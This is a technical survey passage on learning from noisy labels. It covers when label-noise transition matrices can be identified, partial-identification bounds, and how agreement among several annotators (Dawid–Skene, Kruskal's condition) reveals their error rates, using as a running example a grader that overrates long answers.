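De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, explain why the extremes of η̃ are hard to estimate reliably. To estimate η̃ at a single point, a method must use labels from neighbouring points, which are scarce when the input has many dimensions. The best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−a/(2a+d)), where n is the number of labels, d the number of input dimensions, and a the smoothness of η̃. With a = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels. Their method instead selects a group of inputs that the supervisor labels 1 as consistently as possible, and estimates the supervisor's error rates from the label frequencies in that group. The sampling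 error then shrinks with the square root of the group's size, regardless of the number of dimensions, but a bias remains if the group contains inputs of the other class.

All these methods assume constant error rates and can give wrong results when the rates vary. For example, the long-answer grader approves every right answer and rejects every wrong short one. If some answers are certainly right and some short answers are certainly wrong, the chance of approval ranges from 0% to 100%, and the anchor-point method would wrongly put the grader's error rate at zero.

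### Error rates that vary freely

If ρ₀ and ρ₁ can take any value at each input, every target fits every set of labels. To prove this, let η̃(x) be the observed chance of approval and let g(x) be any function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that g is the target probability, and set

ρ₀(x) = η̃(x) and ρ₁(x) = 1 − η̃(x).

The right-hand side of the identity becomes

η̃(x) · g(x) + η̃(x) · (1 − g(x)) = η̃(x).

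The label probabilities no longer depend on the supposed target g, so the labels are compatible with any choice of g. This account assumes that the grader approves an answer with the same probability whether it is right or wrong. The proof extends to more than two classes if we set every row of the error table T(x) equal to the observed label probabilities.

It is tempting to object that no real grader is so useless. In their 2016 paper on input-dependent errors, Menon and colleagues exclude the case by requiring ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) < 1 at every input, so that each label carries some information. But the requirement hardly narrows the choice of target. Let J be a small positive number, which may differ between inputs, and set

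ρ₀ = η̃ − J·g and ρ₁ = (1 − η̃) − J·(1 − g).

These rates satisfy the identity and add up to 1 − J, which is below 1. If η̃ is strictly between 0 and 1, both rates are nonnegative when J is small enough. For example, a grader that approves 98.5% of right answers and 68.5% of wrong ones will approve 70% of all answers when only 5% are right. The requirement therefore determines the target only for inputs that the supervisor always approves or always rejects.

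Suppose the long-answer grader approves 60% of short answers and 70% of long ones. The table shows two cases in which this would happen.

| | World A: long answers are better | World B: the grader overrates long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Long answers that are right | 70% | 40% |
| Right answers the grader approves | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong short answers the grader approves | 0% | 0% |
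| Wrong long answers the grader approves | 0% | 50% |
| **Short answers approved (observed)** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Long answers approved (observed)** | **70%** | **70%** |

A student that learns these labels perfectly will favour long answers in both worlds, which is correct in World A and a mistake in World B. Since the two worlds generate the same training data, using a larger student or a better training method would not help distinguish them from the data alone.

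Describing the answers in more detail doesn't remove the problem. In World B, a long answer that is certainly wrong still has a 50% chance of approval, so World A can produce the same approval rate only if that answer has a 50% chance of being right. A trainer who knows that some long answers are certainly wrong can therefore rule out World A, but being certain about short answers would not be enough.

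Trusted labels could provide such knowledge, and so can repeated labels under suitable conditions. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof by Liu and colleagues that three independent labels per input can identify T(x), but two cannot. Under other conditions, the labels still determine the best decision without identifying the target. To identify the target itself from only one label per input, researchers have proposed several restrictions on how errors arise.

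### Similar errors on similar inputs

A supervisor probably makes similar mistakes on similar inputs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, build this assumption into training. One network estimates a table of error rates, T(x), for each image, and the training objective penalises differences between the tables of neighbouring images with the same label. They argue that this smoothness should make T(x) unique, given unlimited data.

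Assuming that T(x) is smooth does not by itself settle which target is correct. If the supervisor never errs, T(x) is the same at every input and therefore perfectly smooth. An error-free account, such as World A's, fits any labels, so the smoothness assumption never rules it out. The labels also cannot be used to test the assumption, because at least one perfectly smooth explanation always fits them.

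The method of Cheng and colleagues separates the accounts by extracting examples whose labels are very likely correct and using them to learn T(x). This extraction needs its own assumptions, and input-dependent errors can mislead some common versions of it. Berthon and colleagues showed this using points arranged in three rings, with 40% of the labels wrong and the errors concentrated towards the top. They trained a network only on the examples it fitted most easily, which is a common way of finding clean labels. After ten passes through the data, the selection had drifted towards the bottom, where labels were mostly correct. With the long-answer grader, the same procedure could keep mainly short answers and so miss the errors it was meant to measure.

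Cheng and colleagues' method outperformed its rivals on image datasets with synthetic and real errors. It is a workable estimator, but the smoothness assumption does not prove identification.

### Errors that act through parts of the input

An annotator might confuse two kinds of animal because of their ears, whatever else is in the photograph. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) assumes that errors arise in this way. Each of r parts has its own fixed table of error rates, P¹ to Pʳ, and the table for a whole input is a weighted average:

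T(x) = h₁(x)·P¹ + … + hᵣ(x)·Pʳ.

The weights h₁(x) to hᵣ(x) describe how much of each part the input contains. The method gets these weights by decomposing the inputs. It then uses anchor points to learn the part tables.

Under this assumption, the trainer can identify the target if it knows the weights and has enough anchor points. At an anchor point of class i, the label probabilities equal row i of T(x). Suppose the trainer has r anchor points of that class with linearly independent weights, meaning that no point's weights are a linear combination of the others'. These points give r equations for row i of the r part tables, just enough to solve for that row in every table. With enough such points in every class, the trainer can compute T(x) for every input and recover the target wherever T(x) is invertible.

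The data can also contradict the assumption. Extra anchor points give extra equations, and if these conflict, either the weights or the supposed anchor points are wrong. But the trainer must know which inputs are anchor points. When error rates are constant, they are the inputs with the highest and lowest chances of approval. This test fails when the rates vary, because a high chance of approval can mean either that the answer is right or that it is the kind that fools the grader.

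For the long-answer grader, two parts representing "short" and "long" would be enough, together with known right and wrong answers of each length. Those parts are hard to find because a decomposition can reconstruct the inputs well without isolating the feature that causes the errors. Cheng and colleagues also object that forcing T(x) into such a simple form introduces an approximation error, which more data would not remove.

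### Causal structure

The main assumption in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is about how the inputs arise. In a photograph of a house number, the true digit and hidden factors such as lighting and font together cause the image. The annotator's label can depend on both the image and the true digit. If images of different digits form separate clusters, a model can find the clusters without labels, and needs labels only to decide which digit each cluster represents.

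Yao and colleagues argue that this is easier to check than an assumption about errors, because background knowledge or statistical tests of causal direction can show whether the class causes the input. But the method also needs clusters that match the true classes and some reliable labels to name them, which these checks don't cover. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs alone cannot show which class a cluster belongs to, and they claim only that modelling the inputs "encourages" identifiability. Their method recovered the classes in a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents with 45% label noise, where two other methods failed. This dataset is a favourable case because each crescent corresponds exactly to one class.

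Graded answers are a less favourable case. Whether an answer is right depends on what it contains, so the input arguably causes the target, and the distribution of answers may contain no information about which are right. Even if the answers form clusters, these might separate long answers from short ones rather than right ones from wrong ones.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, divide each input into a part X₁ that determines the true class Y and a part X₂ that affects the supervisor's errors. They prove that if a method recovers X₂, the effect of the true class on the label Ỹ reduces to P(Ỹ | Y, X₂), the chance of each label given the true class and X₂. This identifies the effect only conditionally, because the expression contains Y, which nobody observes. They therefore treat confidently fitted labels as true.

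The division could still help a great deal if someone knew it in advance and did not have to discover X₁ and X₂ from the same labels. Suppose X₂ is length, and padding an answer never changes whether it is right. The grader approves 40% of the answers to some question in their short form and 70% when they are padded. This rise is inconsistent with World A, where every approval is due to correctness. If the short answers include anchor points, we can use them to work out the grader's error rates on short answers, and hence η for each piece of content. We can then find the error rates on long answers by comparing these values with the approval rates for the padded versions. We can also use the labels to test the assumption to some extent, because it requires the approval rates of long versions to be a straight-line function of those of short versions.

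### Confidence reported with each label

Berthon and colleagues propose also asking the supervisor for a confidence score with each label, meaning the probability that the label is correct for that input. They assume that anchor points exist and that, when the supervisor makes an error, the choice of wrong class depends only on the input's true class.

With two classes, exact scores for both possible labels identify the target immediately. Let r₁(x) be the probability that an approval of x is correct and r₀(x) the probability that a rejection is correct. Then

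η(x) = η̃(x) · r₁(x) + (1 − η̃(x)) · (1 − r₀(x)).

In World A, every approval of a long answer is correct, so r₁ = 100%. In World B, only 40 of every 70 such approvals are correct, so r₁ = 57%. A grader who reported the correct value of r₁ would reveal which world it was.

In a real dataset, most inputs appear once, with one label and one score. The score for the other label is missing, so Berthon and colleagues fill in the corresponding entries of T(x) with averages. They then alternate between estimating T(x) and retraining the classifier. The resulting estimator approximates the identity above.

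A more serious difficulty is that the scores must be correct at each input, which labels alone cannot test. A grader who is fooled by long answers will probably report too much confidence in them. Berthon and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that a neural network gives with its labels, which they expect to be right on average, but that isn't enough. In World B, with equal numbers of short and long answers, 100 of every 130 approvals are correct, so a grader who reports 77% confidence in every approval is right on average. If that grader also reports, correctly, that every rejection is right, the formula gives 54% for long answers and 46% for short ones. The true figures are 40% and 60%, so the trainer would still conclude that long answers are better.

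## What can be learned without identifying the target

A trainer who cannot determine η(x), the chance that an answer is right, may still be able to make the correct decision about that answer, rank it against others, or bound how often a model could be wrong. Doing so also requires assumptions about the supervisor, but weaker ones.

### When the majority label is correct

Suppose every input has one correct label, so η(x) is always 0 or 1. If the supervisor is right more than half the time on every input, it approves each right answer with probability above one half and each wrong answer with probability below one half. The majority label, the one the supervisor is most likely to give an input, is therefore always correct. The error rate can otherwise vary between inputs in any way.

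With more than two classes, the supervisor can be wrong even more often. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, point out that with ten classes almost 90% of the labels can be wrong, provided the correct label is still the most likely one at every input.

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a tenth of all answers rely on an invented source, and the supervisor has a 91% chance of misjudging each of those and a 1% chance of misjudging any other answer. The supervisor is then 90% accurate overall. A student that learns the majority label will correct the supervisor's occasional errors on ordinary answers but misjudge every answer with an invented source, so it will also be 90% accurate.

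The majority label can also be wrong when the input leaves the truth uncertain. Suppose 60% of the answers that fit some description are right, and the supervisor rejects 40% of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. Then ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0, which add up to much less than 1. But the supervisor approves only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the answers, so the majority label is "reject", although most of the answers are right. The supervisor judges 76% of them correctly by noticing details that the description leaves out. A student that has only the description and rejects them all is right 40% of the time.

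Rewriting the identity for approval rates shows what went wrong:

η̃ − ½ = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(η − ½) + (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2.

If the error rates sum to less than 1, multiplying η − ½ by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ moves the approval chance toward one half but never past it. Adding (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2 can move it past one half. In the example, the first term is 0.06 and the second is −0.2, so the approval chance falls below one half.

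The shift disappears when ρ₀ = ρ₁, which is why the guarantee Menon and colleagues proved in 2016 requires equal error rates on right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that the majority label is the best decision for every possible target only if these rates are equal.

### Error rates that stay clear of one half

A supervisor who is right 50.1% of the time on some input satisfies the majority condition, but a trainer would need about a million labels for that input to be confident which label is more likely. Theorists therefore often assume bounded noise, also called Massart noise. Under the definition in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025), some rule f gives the correct label for every input. The supervisor's label differs from f's with a probability that may vary between inputs but never exceeds a cap b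 below one half.

For rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary and a clear gap, a cap of b means a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2b) times as many labels as it would if every label were correct. That is five times as many for a cap of 40% and fifty times as many for a cap of 49%.

Those figures assume unlimited computing time. Known efficient algorithms guarantee only that the learned rule will disagree with the supervisor at a rate close to b. If a supervisor errs on 2% of cases overall but on up to 30% of a few difficult ones, the correct rule disagrees with 2% of the labels, but the guarantee allows the learned rule to disagree with about 30%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) shows that no efficient algorithm can always stay close to the best achievable error, assuming that Learning with Errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is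 hard. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary training may do much better on a particular task.

### When rankings survive

Menon and colleagues prove that the supervisor's labels rank inputs correctly if the two error rates sum to less than 1 and three further conditions hold:

- the error rates depend on the input only through a score that puts inputs in the same order as η;
- neither error rate falls as η rises towards one half, and neither rises as η increases beyond it;
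- ρ₁ − ρ₀ never increases as the score increases.

By the rewritten identity, the approval chance is one half plus two terms, (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(η − ½) and (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2. If errors are most common where η is near one half, the first term increases with η. If ρ₁ − ρ₀ never increases with η, the second term never decreases. When both conditions hold, the approval chance rises with η.

Without the condition on ρ₁ − ρ₀, approval rates can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose one answer is 60% likely to be right and another is 70% likely. On answers like the first, the supervisor errs 30% of the time whether they are right or wrong. On answers like the second, it rejects 30% of the right ones and all the wrong ones. The first answer then has a 54% chance of approval and the second 49%, so the ranking is reversed even though the supervisor is more accurate on the better answer.

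Menon and colleagues tested a method that relies on these conditions by training it to tell handwritten 6s from 7s. They flipped labels at random, most often for digits near the boundary between the two classes. With about 45% of the labels flipped, the method classified 81% of clean test images correctly, compared with 69% for a standard linear method. The simulated errors followed exactly the pattern the method assumes. People probably make more mistakes on doubtful cases, but the long-answer grader's errors depend on length, which may be unrelated to how doubtful a case is.

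### How much signal the labels carry

Zhu and colleagues measure how well noisy labels support the best decision at each input. With two classes, their relative signal strength is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or zero if that ratio is negative. If an answer is 90% likely to be right and the supervisor approves it 70% of the time, M = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the majority label differs from the best decision, M = 0.

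They then consider all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some level κ on all but a share ε of cases. For K classes and n labels, every learning method has an excess error, on the worst of these problems, of at least

((K − 1)/K)·ε + C/(κ√n),

where C is a constant and excess error means error beyond that of the best possible rule. More labels shrink the term with n, but not the term with ε. With two classes and weak signal on 10% of cases, no method can guarantee an excess error below 5% from the noisy labels alone.

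Training that simply ignores the noise comes close to this limit. If V measures the complexity of the rules the student can learn, and those rules include the majority label, the student's excess error is at most about

ε + (1/κ)·√(V/n).

In the same example, this approaches 10% as the number of labels grows. More elaborate methods can still beat ordinary training on particular problems, but they need further assumptions or better data to guarantee much improvement on every problem. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also finds ordinary training optimal, with a lower limit proportional to the amount of noise.

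Signal strength is more informative than the amount of noise, because the majority label may be correct even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues used photographs in ten categories, with about 40% of the human labels wrong. They trained one simple classifier on correct labels and another on the noisy ones. By comparing the classifiers' predictions, they estimated that the noisy majority label differed from the best decision on at most about 4% of images. That estimate required correct labels, so a trainer with only the supervisor's labels could not make it.

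The result for ordinary training also assumes that there are enough labels for the student's complexity. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large network from scratch on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, because it fitted the errors. A simple classifier did much better, with 95.7% accuracy on the photographs, when it used features that another network had learned without the noisy labels.

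Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case of learning from mostly wrong labels in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added 100 random labels for every correct one in a set of handwritten digits, and a network trained on the result still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, so the correct label was still the most common, with about 11 of every 101 labels, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit.

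Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong digits more common than others, using 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. Heavier noise meant the network needed far more data to reach 90% accuracy, from about 22,000 labels in total with 10 noisy labels per correct one to about 510,000 with 50. In all these experiments, the wrong labels could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. The results therefore don't cover a supervisor who consistently mislabels one kind of image, because the correct label is then no longer the most common for those images.

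### How wrong the student could be

Suppose each case has one of two possible labels, and a trainer knows that a supervisor errs on 15% of cases and that a student disagrees with the supervisor on 10%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a model's disagreement rate with a possibly faulty labeller from its risk, which is its error rate against the truth. The trainer wants to know the student's risk.

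When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let c be the share of all cases on which they disagree and the student is right. The student avoids c of the supervisor's errors and adds 10% − c of its own, so its error rate is

15% − c + (10% − c) = 25% − 2c.

Since c can be anything from 0 to 10%, the student's error rate is between 5% and 25%. The student makes a third as many errors as its supervisor if it is right in every disagreement, and two-thirds more if it is wrong in every one. The labels and the student's outputs can be identical in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which is true. If the ceiling for weak-to-strong training is 95% accuracy, the performance gap recovered could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

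### Bounds from a cap on errors

The 15% in that example also has to come from outside the labels, and often a trainer knows only that the error rate is no higher than some cap. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, worked out what such a cap implies. They advised researchers to estimate the whole identified set instead of choosing one value from it, an approach economists call partial identification.

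Let P be the share of answers the supervisor approves. If at most a share λ of all labels are wrong, the share of answers that are right lies between

P − λ and P + λ,

cut off at 0 and 1. With 70% approval and a cap of 15%, between 55% and 85% of the answers are right.

Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, sets up the problem directly in terms of the table of error rates. Anything a researcher knows about that table can then narrow the range. For instance, if the supervisor mislabels at most a share λ of right answers and at most a share λ of wrong ones, the limits become

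(P − λ)/(1 − λ) and P/(1 − λ),

again cut off at 0 and 1. In the same example, they are about 65% and 82%.

The difference is larger when one class is rare. *Skip sequencing* (2008) applies both versions to a 1990 survey in which 7.3% of respondents reported needing help with bathing or showering. If at most 25% of all responses were wrong, the true share could be anything from 0% to 32.3%, with the highest figure reached if all the errors came from people who needed help and denied it. The true share was at most 9.7% if the 25% limit applies separately to people who needed help and people who did not.

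An overall cap may also imply nothing about a particular kind of case. With a cap of 15%, the supervisor could misjudge every answer of a kind that makes up a tenth of the total. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) instead assumes caps that hold at every input. If the supervisor approves at most a share c₀ of wrong answers and rejects at most a share c₁ of right ones, then

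(η̃(x) − c₀)/(1 − c₀) ≤ η(x) ≤ η̃(x)/(1 − c₁).

For the long answers with 70% approval, c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = 0 give the range of 40% to 70% found earlier.

### What a range is good enough to decide

A range supports a decision when every value in it leads to the same choice. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies such a rule to individual answers. If neither error rate exceeds a cap r, an answer whose approval chance is above (1 + r)/2 is more likely right than wrong. With a cap of one half, an answer that is at most 50% likely to be right has at most a 75% chance of approval, so a trainer can safely accept any answer above that. The long answers have only a 70% chance of approval, so this rule leaves them undecided.

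The larger the gap between two models' approval rates, the more wrong labels it takes to reverse their order. Suppose a supervisor approves 70% of one model's answers and 50% of the other's, and at most a share λ of the labels for each model are wrong. The first model is certainly better if λ is below 10%. At 10% the two could be equally good, and above it the order could be reversed. Economists call this limit a breakdown point. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the first formal definition to Horowitz and Manski, and notes that Jörg Stoye later extended the idea to any claim about the quantity of interest. Reporting the breakdown point lets readers who disagree about the supervisor's accuracy judge whether the comparison holds.

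It also helps to know which labels are unreliable. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) considers a trial in which researchers know which patients' outcomes are unusable and must choose between two treatments. If 10% of outcomes are unusable in each group, the range of possible differences between the treatments is 20 percentage points wide. If instead up to 10% of the outcomes in each group are wrong and nobody knows which, the range can be 40 points wide. For the same reason, a grader who declines to mark difficult answers can be more useful than one who guesses.

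Ranking AI agents by the midpoints of their possible success rates can be misleading. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study language-model judges that decide whether agents have completed their tasks. They cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records of an agent's work, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. When nobody has checked a judge on some kinds of record, they report a range for each agent's success rate and rank one agent above another only if the two ranges don't overlap. In 1,000 simulations, the resulting ranges of possible ranks always included every agent's true rank, while ranking agents by the midpoints of their success-rate ranges never produced the correct order.

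A student whose error rate lies somewhere between 5% and 25% is good enough for a task that tolerates 30% errors, but may not be for one that tolerates only 10%. The range also isn't enough to decide whether the student should replace a supervisor who errs 15% of the time, because that depends on which of them is right in most of their disagreements. An expert could find out by checking a random sample of those disagreements. If the student were right in 80% of the sample, its error rate would be about 9%.

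## What agreement among several supervisors reveals

Expert checks are expensive, but a trainer can often have several ordinary supervisors label the same cases. The trainer can then use their rate of agreement to answer questions that one supervisor's labels can't, even if nobody knows the correct label for any single case.

Two explanations were given earlier for a grader who approves 70% of long answers. In World A, 70% of the answers are right and the grader never errs. In World B, only 40% are right, and the grader approves all of those and half of the wrong ones. Suppose three such graders mark every long answer, and in World B each errs independently of the others.

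| Graders who approve a long answer | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 70% | 47.5% |
| Two | 0% | 22.5% |
| One | 0% | 22.5% |
| None | 30% | 7.5% |

Each grader approves 70% of long answers in both worlds, but the graders never disagree in World A and disagree on 45% of answers in World B. Disagreement distinguishes the two worlds only because the graders' errors are independent. If they all approved the same wrong answers, they would never disagree in World B either.

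### The Dawid–Skene model

Many methods for combining labels descend from a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They proposed it for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Researchers in this area usually call the supervisors annotators.

In the model, each case has a hidden true class, and class i makes up a share πᵢ of all cases. Each annotator m has a confusion matrix Cₘ, whose entry Cₘ(i, j) is the chance that the annotator answers j when the true class is i. The model also assumes conditional independence, so once the true class is known, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. The chance that M annotators give the answers j₁ to j_M is therefore

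P(j₁, …, j_M) = Σᵢ πᵢ · C₁(i, j₁) · … · C_M(i, j_M).

Each annotator's confusion matrix is their table of error rates T. It doesn't vary with the input, so the model treats each annotator's errors as class-conditional noise. The long-answer grader violates this assumption when short and long answers are mixed, but not on long answers alone.

If the trainer knows the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule gives the best label for each case. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and three annotators have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on right and wrong answers alike. The most accurate annotator approves an answer and the other two reject it. The votes have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the answer is right and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is wrong, so the answer has a 49% chance of being right. Majority voting would reject it too, but would not show how close the decision was. If the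 best annotator's accuracy were 95%, the chance would be 67%, and the trainer should accept the answer despite the two rejections.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods, reports that when the confusion matrices are known, this rule's error rate falls exponentially with the number of annotators. But the trainer usually doesn't know them.

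### Estimating the labels and the error rates together

We could estimate the confusion matrices by counting if we knew the true labels, and we could infer the labels with Bayes' rule if we knew the confusion matrices. Since we know neither, Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two calculations, using a general method called expectation–maximization (EM).

A simple starting guess for the probability of each class is its share of the votes. If two of three annotators approve an answer, its initial probability of being right is 67%. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

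- **Maximization:** re-estimate the class shares and confusion matrices, counting each case fractionally. If qₙ(i) is the current probability that case n belongs to class i, the new Cₘ(i, j) is the sum of qₙ(i) over the cases that annotator m labelled j, divided by the sum of qₙ(i) over all the cases that annotator m labelled. The new πᵢ is the average of qₙ(i).
- **Expectation:** recalculate the probabilities for each case with Bayes' rule. The new qₙ(i) is proportional to πᵢ · C₁(i, j₁) · … · C_M(i, j_M), scaled so that the probabilities for the case add up to 1.

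An approved answer with a 67% chance of being right adds 0.67 to an annotator's count of right answers approved and 0.33 to the count of wrong answers approved. The more often annotators side with the apparent truth, the more influence they have over the next round of labels, and an annotator who answers at random ends up with almost none. Not every annotator has to label every case, because the products and counts can leave out missing labels.

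Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but it can settle on a local maximum instead of the best solution overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

Ibrahim and colleagues compare methods on three datasets that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had labelled. The model with EM made fewer errors than majority voting on all three:

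| Dataset | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene with EM |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (762 annotators) | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird (39 annotators) | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE (164 annotators) | 10.3% | 7.3% |

A trainer can train a student on the combined labels. The gains show that the model is useful on these datasets, but measuring those gains required correct labels. Without correct labels, a trainer has to know whether a quite different set of error rates could fit the annotators' answers equally well.

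### Why three annotators can be enough

The simplest case has two balanced classes, and each annotator is right with the same probability p on both. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and define an annotator's skill as

a = 2p − 1.

Skill is 1 for an annotator who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let Zᵢ be +1 when annotator i is correct and −1 otherwise. The annotator's vote is then Vᵢ = Y·Zᵢ, and the average of Zᵢ is pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) = aᵢ. Multiplying two annotators' votes gives

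Vᵢ·Vⱼ = Y²·Zᵢ·Zⱼ = Zᵢ·Zⱼ,

because Y² is always 1. The unknown truth has dropped out. Under conditional independence, the average of Zᵢ·Zⱼ is the product of the two skills, aᵢ·aⱼ.

A single annotator's votes average zero at any skill level, so they can't be used to estimate skill. With two annotators, we can estimate only the product of their skills. If the product is 0.48, the skills could be 0.8 and 0.6, 0.96 and 0.5, or 1 and 0.48, and more cases would not help us tell which pair is correct.

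Three annotators provide three products for three unknown skills. Suppose the products are

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the two products that contain a₁ and dividing by the third gives

a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a₁ = 0.8, and dividing a₁a₂ and a₁a₃ by a₁ gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. The annotators' accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%, calculated only from how often each pair agreed (74%, 66% and 62% of the time).

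However, skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 give the same three products. Agreement data therefore cannot show whether the classes have been swapped, and a single grader's labels leave the same ambiguity. Assuming that one particular annotator is right more than half the time resolves it, because this also fixes the signs of the other skills. With more than two classes, the names can be permuted in more ways, and researchers usually assume that correct answers outweigh confusions in each annotator's confusion matrix.

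Three annotators are enough in principle, but the estimates can be poor when skills are low, because the formula divides by a small number. With 400 cases, the product 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the trainer measured it as 0.19 or 0.29 instead, the estimate of a₁ would be 0.90 or 0.73, respectively.

With three annotators, estimating their skills also uses all the products, leaving none to check the model. A fourth annotator would raise the number of products to six, with only four unknown skills, and the extra products might contradict the model. Even if they don't, the hidden class might still be something other than the truth, such as whether an answer looks convincing.

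### Unequal error rates on right and wrong answers

Most graders don't err equally often on right and wrong answers. Let π be the share of answers that are right, and let J be the factor from the attenuation formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The covariance between two annotators' approvals, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

Jᵢ · Jⱼ · π(1 − π).

Three annotators give three covariances, and the same multiplication and division as before yields Gᵢ = Jᵢ√(π(1 − π)) for each of them. To separate J from π, the trainer needs to look at all three votes at once. For each answer, take each annotator's vote (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), subtract that annotator's overall approval rate, and multiply the three results. The average of this product, divided by G₁G₂G₃, is

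(1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)).

This quantity determines π, the share of answers that are right. If the quantity is 0, π is 50%, and if it is 1.5, π is 20%. The trainer can then calculate each annotator's J and use the annotators' approval rates to find their sensitivities and specificities. The calculation fails if any of the three annotators is guessing, because it then divides by zero.

### Kruskal's condition

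With more than two classes, an annotator may separate some classes well and confuse others completely. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal shows how much confusion is tolerable. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies it to a wide range of models with hidden classes, including Dawid and Skene's.

The condition depends on the Kruskal rank of each confusion matrix, which is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. Each row gives the probabilities of the annotator's answers when a given class is the true one. If those probabilities are the same for dogs and wolves, the Kruskal rank is only 1, however well the annotator recognises other animals. If no row is a linear combination of the others, the rank equals the number of classes, K.

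If every class occurs and three annotators are conditionally independent, their joint answers determine all the confusion matrices and class shares, apart from the names of the classes, whenever

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2.

For two classes the ranks must add up to 6, so none of the three annotators can be guessing. For ten classes they must add up to at least 22, which two annotators of rank 10 and a third of rank 2 would satisfy. The third could answer only yes or no, as long as the chance of a yes is different for each class. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) uses this condition, with two full ranks and a third rank of at least 2, to combine labellers that give partial answers.

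Combining several annotators' answers can also meet the condition. Allman and colleagues divide the annotators into three groups and treat each group's combined answers as those of one annotator. They prove that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 annotators who answer only yes or no are enough for K classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three annotators for two classes and nine for ten.

Their result is generic, meaning it can fail only for exceptional error rates, which make up a vanishingly small part of all the possibilities. Error rates close to these exceptions are still a practical problem, because distinguishing the remaining accounts may take an enormous number of labels. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known.

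Counting unknowns is not a safe substitute for the theorem. Allman and colleagues describe Leo Goodman's example of a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. Infinitely many sets of error rates fit the same data, even though the model has 14 unknowns and the data provide 15 independent frequencies.

Agreement between pairs of annotators can be enough to estimate their confusion matrices if some annotators are experts. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) assumes that for each class there is an annotator who almost never gives that label to a case from another class. The other annotators' answers on the cases this expert puts in the class then reveal one row of their confusion matrices. The trainer doesn't have to know in advance who the experts are. The method also needs fewer labels than methods that use three-way agreement,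 because pairwise agreement is easier to estimate.

### Three labels for each input

The results so far all assume that an annotator's error rates are the same for every input. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) applies Kruskal's theorem separately at each input x, so the table of error rates T(x) can vary freely between inputs. This is the source of the earlier result that three labels per input can identify T(x), apart from the names of the classes, but two cannot. The labels must be independent given the input and the true class, and they must all follow the same T(x). The table must also have full rank, and *InstanT* calls labels that meet this condition "informative".

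With two classes, the three unknowns at x are η(x), ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x). Two interchangeable labels give only two independent frequencies, because the trainer observes how often neither, one or both are approvals, and these shares add up to 1. Three labels give three independent frequencies, so in World B the frequencies in the opening table determine all three unknowns once an assumption settles which class is which.

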